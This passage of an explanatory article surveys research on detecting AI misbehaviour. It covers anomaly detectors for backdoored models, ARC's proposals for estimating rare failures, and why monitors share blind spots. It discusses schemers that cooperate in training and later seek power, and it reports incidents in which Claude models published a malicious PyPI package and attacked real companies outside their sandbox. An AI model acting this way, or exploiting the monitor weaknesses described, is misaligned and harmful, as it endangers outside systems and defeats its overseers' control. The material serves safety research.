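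When Johnston and colleagues considered only questions where the correct method and the faulty rule give the same answer, the best detector for Mistral still scored 0.926. These decisions look normal, so nobody could have found them by checking the answers. But the detector might have responded to the model recognizing a Bob-like name rather than using the faulty rule, and few real anomalies come with a name that marks them.

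### Nudging the weights

Another method doesn't rely on activation patterns at all. Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, test whether small changes to a model's weights affect a new case and the trusted cases alike. If two approvals depend on the same internal machinery, disturbing that machinery should affect both. The procedure has four steps:

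1. Record the model's own output for every trusted case and every new case.
2. Make a long series of small random changes to the weights, keeping them close to their trained values.
3. After each change, measure the loss for every case, which is higher the less probable the original output has become.
4. Calculate how closely the new case's losses follow those of each trusted case, and average the results.

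With $n$ trusted cases $z_i$, the score for a new case $x$ is

$$\text{score}(x) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{Corr}_w\big(\ell(z_i; w),\, \ell(x; w)\big)$$

where $\ell$ is the loss and the correlation is taken over the changed weights $w$. A low score means the trusted cases don't explain the new one. Here is an example with invented losses for one trusted invoice and two new ones:

| Change to the weights | Trusted invoice | Invoice A | Invoice B |
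|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Second | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.10 |
| Third | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| Fourth | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.30 |

Invoice A's losses are always twice those of the trusted invoice, so their correlation is 1. Invoice B's losses have a correlation of 0 with the trusted invoice's, which suggests that the agent approved B for some other reason.

The mathematics gives a reason to expect this difference. For small changes, the covariance between two losses is approximately

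$$\nabla \ell(z)^\top (\beta H + \gamma I)^{-1} \nabla \ell(x)$$

where the gradients show which changes to the weights matter for each case, $H$ describes how sharply the loss on trusted data rises in each direction, and $\beta$ and $\gamma$ control how far the weights can move. A hidden mechanism that leaves normal performance intact should depend mostly on directions in which the trusted loss is nearly flat. Its gradients then have little in common with those of normal cases, and the covariance is small. In a toy network with about 12,500 weights, the 208 sharpest directions contained 90% of the squared length of the gradients for clean images. For images with a backdoor trigger, it took 1,605. Lyons Keenan and colleagues caution that the approximation isn't strictly valid for real networks, so this is an intuition rather than a guarantee.

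### Results on images and language models

Lyons Keenan and colleagues tested the method mainly on backdoors, because researchers can plant these and so know which cases are anomalous. In the image tests, a trigger in the picture makes the model assign it to a class the attacker has chosen. The Defense Effectiveness Rating combines the benefit of a defence with its cost:

$$\text{DER} = \frac{\max(0, \Delta_{\text{attack}}) - \max(0, \Delta_{\text{accuracy}}) + 1}{2}$$

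The first term is the fall in the attack's success rate, and the second is the fall in accuracy on clean images, where a wrongly rejected image counts as an error. A defence that does nothing scores 0.5. One that cuts the attack's success from 98% to 3% and accuracy from 93% to 90% scores $(0.95 - 0.03 + 1)/2 = 0.96$.

When attackers had altered 5% of the training images, the influence-based method had an average rating of 0.93 across 25 combinations of attack and dataset, and the best existing defence averaged 0.83. All the defences were much weaker when attackers had altered only 0.1% of the images, where the averages were 0.63 and 0.59. The researchers gave each detector the threshold that produced its highest rating, which a defender who doesn't know the attack can't do.

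In the language-model tests, a trigger in the prompt made the model give a short hostile reply. The influence-based method's AUROC was above 0.98 in every test, on both Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. Its largest lead over the Mahalanobis detector was 0.982 to 0.554, which is barely better than guessing for the Mahalanobis detector. In that test, the trigger was a biography from which the model had to infer that the user was a software engineer.

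These scores are impressive, but a simple text filter could also have caught the hostile replies, and the detector may have responded partly to the odd output. The image results are better evidence that the method distinguishes mechanisms, because the model gives an image with a trigger the same label as a genuine member of the class. Earlier theorems about undetectable backdoors don't rule out these results, because they concern inspecting a model before anyone has used the trigger. Here the detector receives the triggered input, which ARC expects to make the task far easier.

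The method is slow. With 1,000 changes to the weights, it took about 12 seconds per case for Gemma and 26 for Llama on one high-end chip, compared with about 0.1 seconds for activation-based detectors on Gemma. Checking a million of Llama's decisions would take about 300 days. Lyons Keenan and colleagues therefore suggest running a faster detector first and checking only the cases it flags.

The trusted set also has to be clean. In one image test, the method's AUROC fell from 0.984 to 0.931 when 5% of the trusted images contained the same trigger as the attack. A developer has to trust both the model's outputs on these examples and the reasons for them, and the reasons are hard to verify if they are what the developer is trying to monitor.

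### Ten bad decisions in a million

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms if bad decisions are rare. Suppose an agent makes a million decisions, 10 of them bad. A detector that catches 99% of bad decisions and wrongly flags 1% of good ones will produce these flags:

$$10 \times 0.99 \approx 10 \text{ true}, \qquad 999{,}990 \times 0.01 \approx 10{,}000 \text{ false}$$

Only about one flag in a thousand is correct. For half of the flags to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 1 in 100,000.

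The detector is still useful, because it cuts the decisions to review from a million to about 10,000. At five minutes each, reviewing them would take about 830 hours instead of 83,000. A second detector with the same accuracy would leave only about 100 false alarms if the two made their errors independently. But Johnston and colleagues found that activation-based detectors tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks. An influence-based detector might be a better second check because it uses a different signal, but nobody has yet measured how independent its errors are.

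AUROC can hide this problem because it doesn't depend on how rare the anomalies are. We can convert it into a detection rate by assuming that the scores of normal and anomalous cases follow bell curves with the same spread, and setting the threshold to flag 1% of normal cases.

| AUROC | Anomalies caught at a 1% false-alarm rate |
|---|---|
| 0.791 | 12% |
| 0.936 | 43% |
| 0.982 | 74% |
| 0.9995 | 99% |

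Real scores won't follow these curves exactly, but the table shows why an AUROC of 0.936 is less reassuring than it sounds.

Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, measured detection at a low false-alarm rate. They trained safety classifiers on data that left out seven kinds of misbehaviour, including extreme sycophancy and lying about a tool that had failed. Alone, the classifiers caught 39% of the unforeseen misbehaviour. Adding two detectors of unfamiliar text, one based on Mahalanobis distance and one on how low a probability a language model assigns to the text, raised this to 45%, a bigger improvement than they got from a classifier with 20 times as many parameters.

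A false-alarm rate also applies only to the kind of cases used to measure it. Feng and colleagues set their thresholds using safe conversations similar to the training data. They included a separate set of harmless conversations in Swahili because a detector of unfamiliar text may flag these even though they are harmless. Developers can add such cases to the trusted data, but only once someone has checked that they are harmless.

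Developers can estimate, with a margin of error, how often a detector misses anomalies they know how to create. If it catches 300 out of 300 new invoices that contain a planted trigger, they can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than about 1% of invoices with that trigger. They can't infer from this how often it would miss an anomaly that arose on its own. The detector may also fail to flag a bad decision if the agent made similar decisions for the same bad reason in the trusted set.

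### Harmless decisions with new reasons

Better statistics won't help if the model has a good reason for doing something new. David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, raises this objection in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025). In one of his examples, the AI guarding ARC's imagined diamond defeats a robber's nanobots with nanobots of its own. The diamond is safe for a reason that never appeared in the trusted set, so the detector raises a false alarm. Matolcsi suspects that far smaller changes, such as a robber using a new kind of drill, would do the same. Christiano had warned in 2022 that a detector might flag a creative defence as readily as tampering with the cameras.

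Xu's reply starts with the case where new decisions come from the same distribution as a million trusted examples. Any mechanism that the model uses much more often than once in a million decisions has then probably already appeared, so he expects a false-alarm rate of around one in a million. This works for a single mechanism, but many rare mechanisms can together cause far more false alarms. Suppose a model has 10,000 harmless mechanisms and uses each one once in a million decisions. After a million trusted examples, about 37% of them still haven't appeared, and together they cause false alarms in about 0.37% of decisions. The seriousness of the objection therefore depends on how finely the method distinguishes mechanisms.

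Xu hopes the divisions will be broad. A model that has learned to add should use the same procedure for numbers larger than any it has seen, and an AI journalist could report an unexpected coup in the same way as other news. Filan was sceptical, because someone learning a new board game has to think about new things. A description broad enough to count this as their usual kind of reasoning might also cover an AI that has always been waiting for a chance to seize power.

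When the world does change, ARC wants to ignore how a good result came about and check only how the evidence for it came about. Xu calls this "for the normal reason, for any reason". For example, suppose a payment agent pays half of all invoices, and a bank statement and a supplier's confirmation each show whether the money arrived. Each record shows a payment for 50% of invoices. If the records were independent, both would show a payment for only 25% of invoices. Instead, both show one for 50%, because the money's arrival causes both to show it.

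Any explanation that accounts for 99.9% of the agreement between the two records has to include their common cause, the money's arrival, but it can leave out the very rare cases in which someone faked both. For a new payment, auditors would look for an explanation that still accounts for each record separately but not for their agreement. If someone faked both records, such an explanation exists, and the auditors flag the payment. If the money arrived through an entirely new banking system, its arrival still explains both records and their agreement, so the auditors don't flag the payment.

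Matolcsi describes a related proposal that relies on faked evidence being fragile. If an honest agent carries out only half of the steps needed to pay a supplier, the money may not arrive, but the records will consistently show that it didn't. Carrying out only half of a plan to fake the records may leave one record showing a payment and another showing none. Auditors could therefore delete some steps from an agent's plan, use a model to predict the results, and check whether the predicted records ever contradict each other.

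He thinks this is clever but sees several difficulties:

- A plan with 20 steps has more than a million possible subsets, although an efficient search might solve this.
- An agent could hire someone to fake both records. Hiring is a single step, so deleting it may never produce a contradiction.
- If a fraudster is trying to fake the records and an honest agent protects them, deleting half of the agent's steps leaves one record unprotected. The contradiction then makes the honest agent look guilty.

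According to Matolcsi, ARC acknowledges that the last case is a weakness and has no solution for it. Deleting parts of the explanation instead of parts of the plan might get around the problem of hired help, but he never understood how that would work. He still supports experiments that delete steps or add noise to a model's activations to see whether this exposes deception. These experiments don't depend on the rest of ARC's programme.

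### A schemer that always acts for the same reason

A schemer is a model that behaves well only until it can get away with misbehaving. Matolcsi objects that a schemer may never do anything for an unusual reason, because it cooperates during training and later betrays its developers for the same reason, which is to gain power. If it also committed small acts of sabotage during training that nobody noticed, the trusted set contains bad behaviour too.

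Filan asked Xu about an AI that checks the date every morning, cooperates if it is before day 50, and otherwise tries to take over. Xu replied that any explanation of its good behaviour in training has to include the fact that the check always gave the same result. On day 50 the result changes, so the explanation no longer applies, and the detector can flag the change before anyone knows what the AI is about to do.

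This is a good answer for any condition that never varied in training, including "Could I get away with it?" But it requires flagging every such condition, and most are harmless. As Xu acknowledged, a model trained before 2024 would set off an alarm the first time it saw a date in 2024. Christiano's method also tends to flag too much, because it flags an output if any plausible explanation fails, even when a broader one such as "it does whatever helps it gain power" still applies. So it could in principle catch a schemer, but only by raising more false alarms. Matolcsi doubts that anyone can find a rule that catches the schemer and avoids most of the false alarms.

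Frequent alarms are acceptable for some uses, such as payments that a company can hold for a day while someone reviews them. But ARC notes that in some high-stakes situations, even a temporary shutdown could be catastrophic, or people might be unable to judge the flagged action.

### No algorithm yet

Matolcsi considers these problems less worrying than the fact that nobody knows what the algorithm would look like. He illustrates this with a simpler task that ARC often worked on. Developers have a slow model they trust and train a fast one to give the same answers. An anomaly is easy to define here as any case where the fast model's answer differs from the one the slow model would have given. The challenge is to detect anomalies without running the slow model.

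Matolcsi saw no solution even in this case. Suppose the slow model plays chess by examining every possible continuation, and the fast one is a neural network that usually picks the same moves. To detect when the network deliberately plays badly, we might have to match its activations to steps in the exhaustive search, but there is no reason to think they correspond.

ARC's researchers accept some of this criticism. In the discussion under *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, one of them said false alarms were among the objections that worried him most. But he thought a general method of explaining neural networks would probably be valuable even if this use of it failed. Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in 2026, and in *Returning to ARC* he expects the main bottleneck to be finding explanations at all. He still believes explanations could help developers train models to produce good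 results for the right reasons, but says ARC has spent little time on this recently. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete.

In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), ARC researcher Michael Winer, speaking for himself, writes more bluntly that nobody has turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture or provided serious evidence for it. He can't explain how it would work and doubts that anyone else at ARC could, although many of his colleagues remain optimistic. He describes it as "mostly on the back burner" while ARC works on understanding why models perform well and on estimating rare failures from their weights. For now, developers must rely on the statistical detectors to flag unusual decisions. These can show that a case differs from the trusted ones, but not whether the difference matters.

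## Estimating rare failures without waiting for them

A detector can hold a suspicious payment, but developers also want to know before release how often an agent will approve a bad one. They can ask this about any model, because a failure rate means the same thing whether the model's decisions come from a planner, a few drives or a hundred weak cues.

The failure rates that matter can be tiny. By the $3/n$ rule, showing that a rate is below one in a billion takes about three billion tests with no failures. Researchers are trying to estimate these rates with far fewer tests, either by extrapolating from how close a model came to failing or by calculating the rate from its weights.

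### Extrapolating from near misses

A prompt that a language model refuses once might still get a harmful answer on the thousandth attempt. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call the probability that a prompt produces a given behaviour the prompt's elicitation probability. An ordinary test records only a pass or a failure, but the elicitation probability also shows how likely a prompt that passed is to fail on another attempt.

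Much of the risk comes from the few prompts with the highest elicitation probabilities. Let $Q(n)$ be the level that only one prompt in $n$ exceeds. Jones and colleagues assume that, for large $n$,

$$-\log(-\log Q(n)) = c + d \log n$$

They estimate $c$ and $d$ from the ten highest-scoring prompts in the test set and extend the line to larger $n$. The assumption comes from extreme value theory, which shows that the largest values of many random quantities follow one of three patterns. This line corresponds to the Gumbel pattern. In practice, it means that every tenfold increase in prompts multiplies the logarithm of $Q$ by the same factor. In this invented example, the factor is two-thirds:

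| Number of prompts | Logarithm of $Q$ (base 10) | $Q$ | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −6 | 0.0001% | Measured |
| 1,000 | −4 | 0.01% | Measured |
| 10,000 | −2.67 | 0.2% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | −1.78 | 1.7% | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | −1.19 | 6.5% | Forecast |

The researchers tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 90,000 prompts, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all sample sizes, 72% were that close. Forecasts that are too low give developers false confidence. The method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

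They also forecast how often different system prompts would lead a model to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. For the worst system prompt, the forecast probability was wrong by 5 percentage points on average.

A deployment can be risky even if no single prompt is. If $p_i$ is the elicitation probability of prompt $i$, the chance of at least one failure is

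$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n} (1 - p_i)$$

With 100,000 prompts that each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a failure, this comes to 63%.

These forecasts don't come with a margin of error, and Jones and colleagues checked them only for deployments up to 1,000 times larger than the test set. They also assumed that deployment prompts come from the same distribution as the tests. An attacker who adapts to the model would violate that assumption.

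The method also relies on the worst prompt in a million being a more extreme version of the worst in a thousand. A backdoor may not follow this pattern. If one secret reference number gets any invoice approved, testing invoices without that number provides no evidence of the backdoor. The invented payment agent poses a similar problem because its answer to a given prompt never varies. Every elicitation probability is therefore 0 or 1, with no intermediate values to extrapolate from.

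### Calculating a rate from the weights

In *Low probability estimation*, a talk about work at ARC, Hilton (2025) describes the more ambitious approach. Researchers start with a model, a distribution of inputs and a precise definition of catastrophe. They then try to estimate the probability of a catastrophe too rare for random sampling to find.

Hilton's example is a model that behaves well until it concludes the year is 2032. Testers could change the dates on news articles, but the model might notice that other details don't fit. With a good estimator, they could describe a distribution of articles instead of having to write a convincing one. The president's name and other details would vary at random, so a few of the possible articles would be convincing. The estimator would use the model's internals to estimate how likely the trigger is.

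For the payment agent, the calculation is easy. It pays a stranger only if the request is urgent and logging is off. Suppose 10% of requests come from strangers, 5% are urgent and logging is off 1% of the time, all independently. The rate of suspicious approvals is then

$$0.1 \times 0.05 \times 0.01 = 0.00005$$

or 1 in 20,000. ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives a more extreme example, in which a catastrophe requires three independent conditions that each have a one-in-a-million chance. The probability is $10^{-18}$, so estimating it by sampling would take about $10^{18}$ runs. Estimating the three conditions separately takes about three million.

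Both calculations depend on the conditions being independent. If fraudsters mark half of all strangers' requests as urgent, the payment agent's rate rises to 1 in 2,000.

### The matching sampling principle

ARC's matching sampling principle is a conjecture that methods like this can always do at least as well as sampling. Suppose sampling runs a network $M$ on $1/\varepsilon^2$ random inputs. With the same amount of computation, and with a suitable explanation of the network's structure, a "mechanistic" estimator should achieve

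$$\left(\text{estimate} - \mathbb{E}[M(x)]\right)^2 \le \varepsilon^2 \, \text{Var}[M(x)]$$

The right-hand side is the expected squared error of sampling. The full principle requires this accuracy on average over many questions about the network, because an explanation tested on only one question could simply contain the answer.

ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but the main rule is never to assume that unexamined behaviour resembles examined behaviour. For example, suppose a network accepts $2^{20}$ possible inputs, about a million, and a rough analysis suggests that its average output is 0. Someone then tries 100 inputs and gets an output of 1 every time. Sampling would estimate the average as 1. Without an explanation for those outputs, a mechanistic estimator would give $100/2^{20}$, about 0.0001, because it would change the estimate for only the 100 tested inputs and keep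 it at 0 for the rest.

ARC believes that if the network does always output 1, there is a short explanation of why, and the estimator could answer 1 once it had that explanation. That would make the rule less perverse than it looks. The rule makes sense for a model that may behave well only when it recognises a test, because clean results from such a model should count for little until someone can explain why they would continue.

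As in ARC's plan for detecting anomalies, only an algorithm has to use the explanation, which could be as large as the network. ARC aims only to match sampling across networks in general, because some details of a network may be effectively random, leaving no shortcut to checking them. It expects a method that always matches sampling to do much better than sampling on trained networks, which have more structure to exploit.

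### Cumulant propagation

Cumulant propagation estimates a network's average output without running it on any input. Cumulants are numbers that describe a distribution. The first is the mean, the second-order ones are variances and covariances, and higher ones measure how the distribution departs from a bell curve. The method has three steps:

1. Summarise the distribution of inputs by its cumulants.
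2. Use the weights to calculate approximate cumulants for each layer from those of the layer before.
3. Read off the mean of the output.

The simplest example is a single neuron that computes $\max(0, x)$, where $x$ comes from a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1). Negative inputs contribute nothing, so the mean output is

$$\int_0^\infty x \, \frac{e^{-x^2/2}}{\sqrt{2\pi}} \, dx = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}} \approx 0.399$$

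The mean of the squared output is ½, half its value for $x$ itself. The variance is therefore $\tfrac{1}{2} - \tfrac{1}{2\pi}$, or about 0.341.

Suppose two of these neurons have independent inputs, and a third subtracts the second's output from the first's and replaces any negative result with zero. The difference has a mean of 0 and a variance of 0.341 + 0.341 = 0.682. If it followed a bell curve, the third neuron's mean output would be the difference's standard deviation times 0.399, or 0.826 × 0.399 = 0.329.

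The exact answer is $1/(2\sqrt{\pi})$, or about 0.282. The estimate is too high because the difference doesn't follow a bell curve. A quarter of the time, for instance, both of the first two neurons output zero and the difference is exactly zero. Correcting for the fourth cumulant lowers the estimate to 0.313. (The third cumulant is zero here because the difference is symmetric.)

The method works better on wider networks. When a neuron adds up hundreds of weakly related contributions, the total is usually close to a bell curve, which a few cumulants describe well. The same is true of an agent that adds up a hundred independent weak cues. Its overall behaviour can be easy to estimate even though it is hard to explain one cue at a time.

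### Success with random networks

Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (May 2026) showed in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* that a refined version of cumulant propagation is more efficient than sampling on wide networks with random weights. MLPs, or multilayer perceptrons, are networks in which every neuron in one layer feeds every neuron in the next. With four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the method sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the computation. The researchers also proved that, for a fixed depth and sufficiently high accuracy, the advantage grows in proportion to the network's width. The theorem assumes polynomial activation functions and concerns the average error over random weights, so it doesn't guarantee the result for any particular network.

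The gains were larger for rare events. In one experiment, which estimated the chance of a final value above 3, the method used about as much computation as drawing 5,695 samples. That many samples would be nearly useless for events much rarer than 1 in 5,695. The method's typical error was under 30% for events 100 times rarer than that, and it beat all the alternatives until the events were nearly 10,000 times rarer.

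These comparisons count arithmetic operations. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* notes that the current code often takes longer to run than sampling, because nobody has seriously tried to optimise it.

Depth is a bigger problem, because approximation errors build up from layer to layer. The best versions beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and by 10 to 100 with four. With eight, they did worse than sampling once they tracked cumulants up to the fourth order.

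ARC then helped organise a public contest to find better methods. The first main round used random networks with 32 layers, and AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* reports that the best entries tended to use variations of sampling. The organisers made the networks wider and shallower for the second round to give cumulant methods a better chance. *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026), a participant's survey of the entries, reports that one team reduced the error of ARC's third-order method by 77% at the last layer, but that the result was still about eight times worse than running the network on a carefully arranged set of inputs.

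### A trained network with 432 parameters

Trained networks are harder, even when tiny. ARC's *AlgZoo* is a collection of small networks that learned simple tasks, such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list.

The smallest network for this task has 10 parameters and handles lists of two numbers. ARC's researchers worked out that it goes wrong only when the two numbers are almost equal, because it gives them the same weight to within about 1 part in $2^{11}$. From this they calculated an error rate of

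$$\frac{1}{2\pi \times 2^{11}} \approx \frac{1}{13{,}000}$$

which is very close to the measured rate. Sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs to be as accurate. For a network with 32 parameters and lists of three numbers, they roughly matched sampling by exploiting approximate symmetries in the weights.

The next network they studied closely has 432 parameters, handles lists of ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. Before any analysis, a mechanistic estimate of its accuracy would be 10%, since there are ten possible positions. The researchers worked out what several of its 16 hidden neurons do, including one that approximately tracks the largest number so far, leaving out the most recent. But most of the others are densely connected, and the researchers couldn't turn their partial understanding into a good estimate of the accuracy. Testing the network on 10,000 random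 lists would typically give an estimate within about 0.2 percentage points of its true accuracy.

ARC would consider it a "major research breakthrough" to match sampling on this network. When it announced the contest in June 2026, ARC still described good estimation for trained networks as challenging "even for tiny models".

Better sampling is also a strong competitor. In importance sampling, researchers include more of the relevant cases in the tests and then correct for the change. For the payment agent, they could make half of the requests urgent instead of 5%, and count each urgent one as a tenth of a request. Hilton describes tests on language models with one to four layers, where the target was an output with a probability between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Each method was limited to about as much computation as 100,000 runs. Importance sampling did best, ahead of a method that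 used the model's final activations, and both beat ordinary sampling.

### What certifying a deployed model would take

Estimators would first have to account for the structure that training creates, which low-order cumulants can miss completely. Suppose a hidden unit adds 20 to an agent's score on one input in a billion. The unit determines the outcome whenever it is active, but it raises the variance of the score by only about 0.0000004, so a summary based on means and variances would barely change.

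ARC hopes to record such structure as it forms, by updating an explanation at every training step. Winer, in his account of ARC's research, gives a reason for not waiting until training ends. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient observer learns more from its code than from its inputs and outputs. Studying the finished weights of a network scrambled this way would be hopeless. Watching the training might get around this, but it might also double the cost of training, and an outside auditor who receives only the finished model couldn't do it. Winer says ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type.

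Real inputs are another obstacle, because no formula describes the invoices a company will receive. Winer suggests learning the distribution of inputs from samples while still analysing the model mechanistically. He reasons that training has shaped the model to look good to its developers, and possibly to fool them, whereas nothing has shaped the natural world to do so. Fraudulent invoices are an exception, because people design them to deceive.

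Finally, the calculation needs a mathematical definition of failure. "The output is above 3" is precise, but "the agent approved a fraudulent invoice" requires a way to decide which invoices are fraudulent. *Competing with sampling* suggests having a team of AI models investigate each output, but acknowledges that a smarter model could fool them. The estimator might then correctly predict how often the investigators would object, but that rate could be far below the true failure rate. Winer thinks the most neglected part of ARC's programme is the question of what to align a model to.

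In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano describes the programme as two bets. The first is that everything a network does has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation isn't much harder than training the network, and he puts the chance of that at less than even. If the programme is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant chance that ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months.

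## Combining the methods when judging one model

An assessor deciding whether a company can rely on one particular model needs several of these methods, because each supplies something that another lacks. A search for decision-relevant features needs a decision to explain, and a detector of unusual decisions needs a trusted set that someone has checked. The work could go in this order:

1. Map the model's behaviour and pick out the contexts where it does something suspicious.
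2. Find the features that drive its decisions in those contexts.
3. Read what the model believed about its situation at the time.
4. Intervene on those features and beliefs to confirm that they matter.
5. Monitor the model in deployment.

Mapping comes first because it needs no access to the model's internals and no theory about the cause, and it narrows millions of decisions to a few worth explaining. Belief readings produce many false alarms, so they come after the feature search, when an assessor who already suspects that a decision depended on logging can ask one specific question about a few tokens. Interventions need candidates to test, and if changing a candidate doesn't change the decision, the assessor goes back to the second step. Monitoring comes last because it has to catch whatever the other steps missed.

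### The payment agent from start to finish

Suppose the invented payment agent has to infer from its surroundings whether logging is on, so $L$ in its formula, $-1 + 4K + 2U - 2L$, represents whether it believes logging is on. The assessors try all eight combinations of cues and find one suspicious decision: the agent approves an urgent request from a stranger when logging is off. The decision reverses if the request isn't urgent, or if logging is turned on and the agent notices.

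A probe for $L$ then shows which tests count as evidence of how the agent acts when it believes logging is off. Suppose the assessors turned logging off for 1,000 urgent requests from strangers, and the agent rejected 900 and approved 100. The probe indicates that the agent still believed logging was on in all 900 cases it rejected, so only the 100 approvals count. The high rejection rate is therefore not evidence that the agent is wary of strangers when it believes logging is off.

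To confirm this, the assessors overwrite the belief and leave the real log unchanged. The agent now rejects the 100 requests it had approved and approves the 900 it had rejected. The assessors then cut the urgency weight to 0.5 and repeat all eight combinations to check that this removes only the suspicious approval.

In the repaired agent, the shorter formula $-1 + 4K$ predicts all eight decisions, so a monitor can hold any payment the formula doesn't predict. If a fraudster finds a wording that triples the strength of the urgency cue, the score is $-1 + 3 \times 0.5 = 0.5$ and the agent approves the request, but the monitor holds the payment.

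Because such wordings exist, eight tests don't cover everything the agent might receive. The assessors therefore run the repaired agent on 3,000 randomly chosen requests and find no bad approvals. They can now write:

> The original agent approved requests from strangers because the requests were urgent and it believed logging was off. In the repaired agent, fewer than 1 in 1,000 of this company's requests lead to a bad approval, with 95% confidence.

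The second sentence depends on several assumptions:

- Future requests resemble the sample, so fraudsters don't adapt.
- The assessors recognised every bad approval.
- The agent believes that logging is off as often in the tests as it will in deployment.
- Nobody changes the agent or the software around it.

The statement combines a causal claim with a rate claim, and it allows for rare wordings that still get a stranger's request approved. The monitor needs its own 95% limit, based on planted bad approvals. Each of the two limits has a 5% chance of being wrong, so the assessors can be at least 90% confident that both are right.

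### Tracing the causes of real incidents

Anthropic used similar steps on real models in its September 2026 investigation of several cybersecurity exercises that a configuration error had connected to the internet. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used login details leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database.

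In its first report, Anthropic said that Claude appeared to attack real targets because it believed they were simulated. It now says it shouldn't have made such a strong claim based only on what the model wrote. When researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the outputs from the incident one at a time, the copies judged 79% of them to come from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly recognised evidence that the systems were real in its reasoning for only about 1% of its actions.

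The researchers also edited the transcript and let the model continue. When they added signs that the internet was real shortly before Mythos 5 committed to uploading the package, the share of runs in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still acted outside its sandbox in roughly 45% of runs. A line stating outright that the host was on the public internet stopped every upload by the original route, although the model looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of runs. A reminder of the task's limits stopped the model 90% of the time when placed immediately before its next action, but only 40% of the time when the model had taken three turns since.

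Claude Opus 4.7, which attacked a real company in another of the incidents, responded to different cues. It already recognised that the company was real, and with further evidence of this it still acted against the target about two-thirds of the time. A banner saying that access wasn't permitted lowered the rate from 69% to 23%, and a direct prohibition from the operator lowered it to zero. Similar attacks can therefore have different causes and need different remedies.

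Readings of activations were less conclusive. Mythos 5's reasoning referred to a simulated environment at 234 actions. For 44 of these, natural language autoencoders produced descriptions suggesting that the environment was real. Anthropic considers this only weak evidence that the model had unspoken doubts, because the descriptions can be false. It trusts written reasoning and answers to follow-up questions more, because researchers have more experience interpreting them, even though both depend on the model's honesty.

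These experiments support causal claims about particular moments in the incidents, but they don't explain how the models came to behave this way. Anthropic found similar biased reasoning in transcripts from training, but it didn't become more common as training continued, and Anthropic did not identify a definitive root cause. Adding more training environments aimed at alignment did reduce biased reasoning on a separate test. This is evidence that the added training helps, but it doesn't show what caused the behavior, because a remedy can work without addressing the original cause.

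The investigations of the UK incident left a similar gap. AISI couldn't tell how much of the newer models' improvement came from recognising tests. Anthropic's own assessment, published alongside AISI's in October, suggests that better alignment training may have helped, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Järviniemi and colleagues say Mythos 5's alignment training may carry over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions. Checking this would require detailed information about how Anthropic trained the model.

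### Checks that miss the same failures

Agreement between several weak methods is reassuring only if they would go wrong for different reasons. Suppose two checks each miss 20% of failures, and a failure is caught if either check flags it. If their misses are independent, together they miss only $0.2 \times 0.2$, or 4%. If they always miss the same failures, adding the second check still leaves 20% missed.

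Real checks are probably somewhere in between. Suppose a share $s$ of failures has some cause that hides it from every check, and each check independently misses a share $q$ of the rest. The share that all $k$ checks miss is

$$s + (1-s)\,q^k$$

If $s$ is 15%, each check misses 20% overall when $q$ is about 5.9%.

| Number of checks | Missed by all, if independent | Missed by all, with a 15% shared blind spot |
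|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 15.3% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 15.0% |

With the shared blind spot, a third check hardly helps, so assessors should look for common causes before they add more checks. Likely ones include:

- **The trusted set.** If it contains a fraudulent approval, detectors that use activations and detectors that use weights may both treat similar frauds as normal.
- **Evaluation awareness.** If the model recognises the tests, both the behaviour map and the activation readings describe how it acts when it expects an assessor.
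- **The model's own account.** People and AI monitors can read the same misleading reasoning and draw the same wrong conclusion.
- **The list of situations.** Anthropic had never tested a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no permitted solution, so its pre-release tests didn't anticipate the incidents.
- **The grader.** The same AI judge may label the behaviour for the map and the training examples for a probe.

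When Anthropic tested its monitors on the three incidents it had studied in depth, its live monitors, which can block actions, reliably caught the behaviour. But a new offline monitor that reads the model's reasoning would have missed the PyPI attack, because the reasoning misled it into accepting that the environment was simulated. Anthropic's first report had relied on the same reasoning. A probe wouldn't depend on the written reasoning, but a probe for knowingly causing harm might also miss the attack if the model sincerely believed that nothing was real.

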